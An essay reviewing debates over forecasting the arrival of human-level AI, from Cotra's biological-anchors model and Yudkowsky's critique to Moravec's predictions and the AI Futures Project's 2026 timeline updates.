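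Astral Codex Ten describes the distance to human-level AI as about twelve orders of magnitude. Starting from 2020, growth of 3.6-fold a year would cover that distance by 2042, and growth of 10.7-fold a year would cover it by 2032. Crox got a similar result by putting the new figures into Tom Davidson's updated version of Cotra's model, which moved the median date from 2043 to 2030.

The corrected date still depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Epoch AI's Anson Ho thinks the rate could be anywhere from 2-fold to 50-fold a year. If training hardware grows 3.6-fold a year, as Crox's figures imply, the twelve orders of magnitude would be covered in 2034 at the low end of Ho's range and would already have been covered in 2025 at the high end.

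### Yudkowsky's case against dating

Yudkowsky argues that such errors are unavoidable because forecasters can graph only one of the three things that determine the date, which is how much computing is available. The other two are how much people will know about designing minds and how much computing a mind takes at each level of that knowledge.

In the notation used earlier, where H(T, A) is the computing power that algorithm A needs for task T, human-level AI becomes possible in the first year *t* when:

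computing available in year *t* ≥ the lowest H(T, A) among the algorithms people know in year *t*

We can learn little about any of those algorithms from an estimate based on the brain, because the brain uses a different one. Yudkowsky accepts that there will eventually be enough computing to run an algorithm people know, because available computing grows and people rarely forget how to do things, but he denies that anyone can say when.

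He compares the method to reasoning from energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI would arrive when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. People see the mistake because they know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thinks brains and AI systems will use computation just as differently, and that forecasters miss this only because they know less about how each uses computation.

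He also objects to treating errors as equally likely in both directions. A 2006 estimate that AI would need as much computing as evolution had used, about 10⁴³ operations, was predictably too high, because researchers would look for methods that needed less. This objection also applies to the symmetrical spreads in the illustration above. Lowering its middle estimate to 10¹⁴ would raise the chance that the field is fast enough from 95 to 98 percent.

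His most concrete test applies Cotra's assumption to the past. If the computing needed halves every two to three years, researchers should have been able to match GPT-2 with pre-2017 methods and about twice the computing, and AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at Go, with 2006 methods and 8 to 16 times the computing. He found both implausible. The LSTM experiments by Gundlach and colleagues later gave him some support, because the older networks fell further behind as the runs grew.

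Yudkowsky's own early forecasting was no better. In 1999 he thought 2020 was the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to surpass humanity. He brings up the forecast himself but doesn't think it shows that nobody else can do better.

### The defence of hardware forecasts

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written widely on AI forecasting, replied in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay that he thought hardware explained more of AI's progress than growth in the number of researchers did. Computing used for AI had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers had grown by only a few. He therefore thought forecasts should give hardware the most attention, even if it was not the only input.

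Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher, asked whether any reasonable amount of extra hardware would let a 1960s-style chatbot compete with GPT-3. Mark Xu suggested that each algorithm makes good use of computing only up to some point, and that a new algorithm mainly raises that point. His answer fits both views. In his account, hardware supplies most of the growth, but it stops helping unless researchers keep finding new algorithms.

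Paul Christiano used data from chess to compare the effects of hardware and software. With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 computer championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. With modern hardware and the old software, it could have won at less than a thousandth of the cost. By this measure hardware mattered more. But software mattered far more for reaching the 2015 standard, because no realistic amount of hardware would have raised the old programs to that level. Human-level AI is like the 2015 standard because no program had reached it when forecasters made their predictions. So the chess data seem to me to favour Yudkowsky slightly.

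Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, defended Cotra's model differently in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He argued that the model gives a rough latest date for transformative AI, because once developers can afford one expensive way to build it, somebody will probably have built it that way or a cheaper way. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of the method but still found it useful for estimating this latest date.

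A latest date is valid only if the expensive route works. Yudkowsky doubted that it would. He expected GPT-3's exact design, made as large as a brain, to level off at about what GPT-4 would be able to do. Developers have since gone far beyond that with systems of the same family. But they also changed the training, notably by teaching models to reason before they answer, so this isn't quite the test he described. It still makes Karnofsky's assumption look more likely to be right than Yudkowsky's.

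### Was Moravec roughly right?

Yudkowsky presents Moravec as having predicted human-level AI for about 2010, which would make him plainly wrong. Karnofsky reads the prediction as 2010 to 2020 and is still impressed by it, because most people in 1988 thought such machines were nowhere in sight. A forecast that missed by a decade or two would be far better than that common view. Karnofsky makes a similar argument against Yudkowsky's appeal to "Platt's law", a half-joking rule that AI forecasts always put human-level AI 30 years away. If human-level AI arrives in the 2030s or 2040s, people who spent the past few decades saying it was "a few decades" away were giving good advice.

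Other readers disputed what Moravec had predicted. Christiano found only a forecast that the hardware would be available in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and in a $1,000 computer by 2030. He took the surrounding text to suggest that AI would arrive at some point between those dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, pointed to a passage about human equivalence in 40 years, or 2028. The writer Gwern Branwen noted that Moravec thought researchers needed cheap hardware before they could start, and that results would come later. Yudkowsky replied that Moravec may have changed his forecast between 1988 and 1998.

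If human-level AI arrives around 2028, Moravec's date will look remarkably accurate, though his reasoning will have been only partly right. Cheap computing did come before the AI boom, as he expected. But companies trained the leading systems with far more computing than he allowed for, and spent far more money than he thought anyone would.

Critics disagree in the same way about Cotra. Astral Codex Ten credits her with a method that would have produced a good forecast if one input had been corrected. Deep learning is still the dominant approach, but *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* counts letting models reason for longer as the kind of change Yudkowsky expected. It also argues that averaging several estimates helps only if a sound process produced them. The input that threw off Cotra's date was algorithmic progress, which is the kind of thing Yudkowsky said nobody could graph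 in advance. She could have measured it better, but even in 2026 the measurements disagree.

### Forecasting from measured progress

Forecasters in 2026 mostly start from what AI systems can already do. The AI Futures Project, which includes Kokotajlo, still uses effective computing in its model but doesn't base the amount needed on the brain. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the project first based this amount on time horizons, the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete. Nobody knew what length would be enough to replace a company's programmers, or whether any length would. In August the project also began using AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their programmers.

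In November the group changed its forecast sharply. METR, an organisation that measures AI systems' abilities, had investigated Anthropic and estimated that its progress was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI itself is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4 percent.

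They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, previously gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Different ways of extending the data, none of which involves counting synapses, put the arrival of the AI researcher between February 2027 and the middle of 2028.

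The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. In *Quickly, There's No Time* he worries that some people are overreacting, and notes that when growth is exponential, small differences in acceleration can move a date a long way. Outsiders also can't check all of the evidence because, according to his *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the published version of METR's report.

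These forecasts change a lot. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2027 in January 2025, 2028 a month later and the end of 2029 by August, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In April 2026, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved his date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Forecasters can at least find out quickly when they are wrong, whereas Moravec had to wait decades to learn whether his forecasts were accurate. The group's *AI 2027* scenario included detailed predictions for 2025. Within weeks of the year's end, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75 percent.
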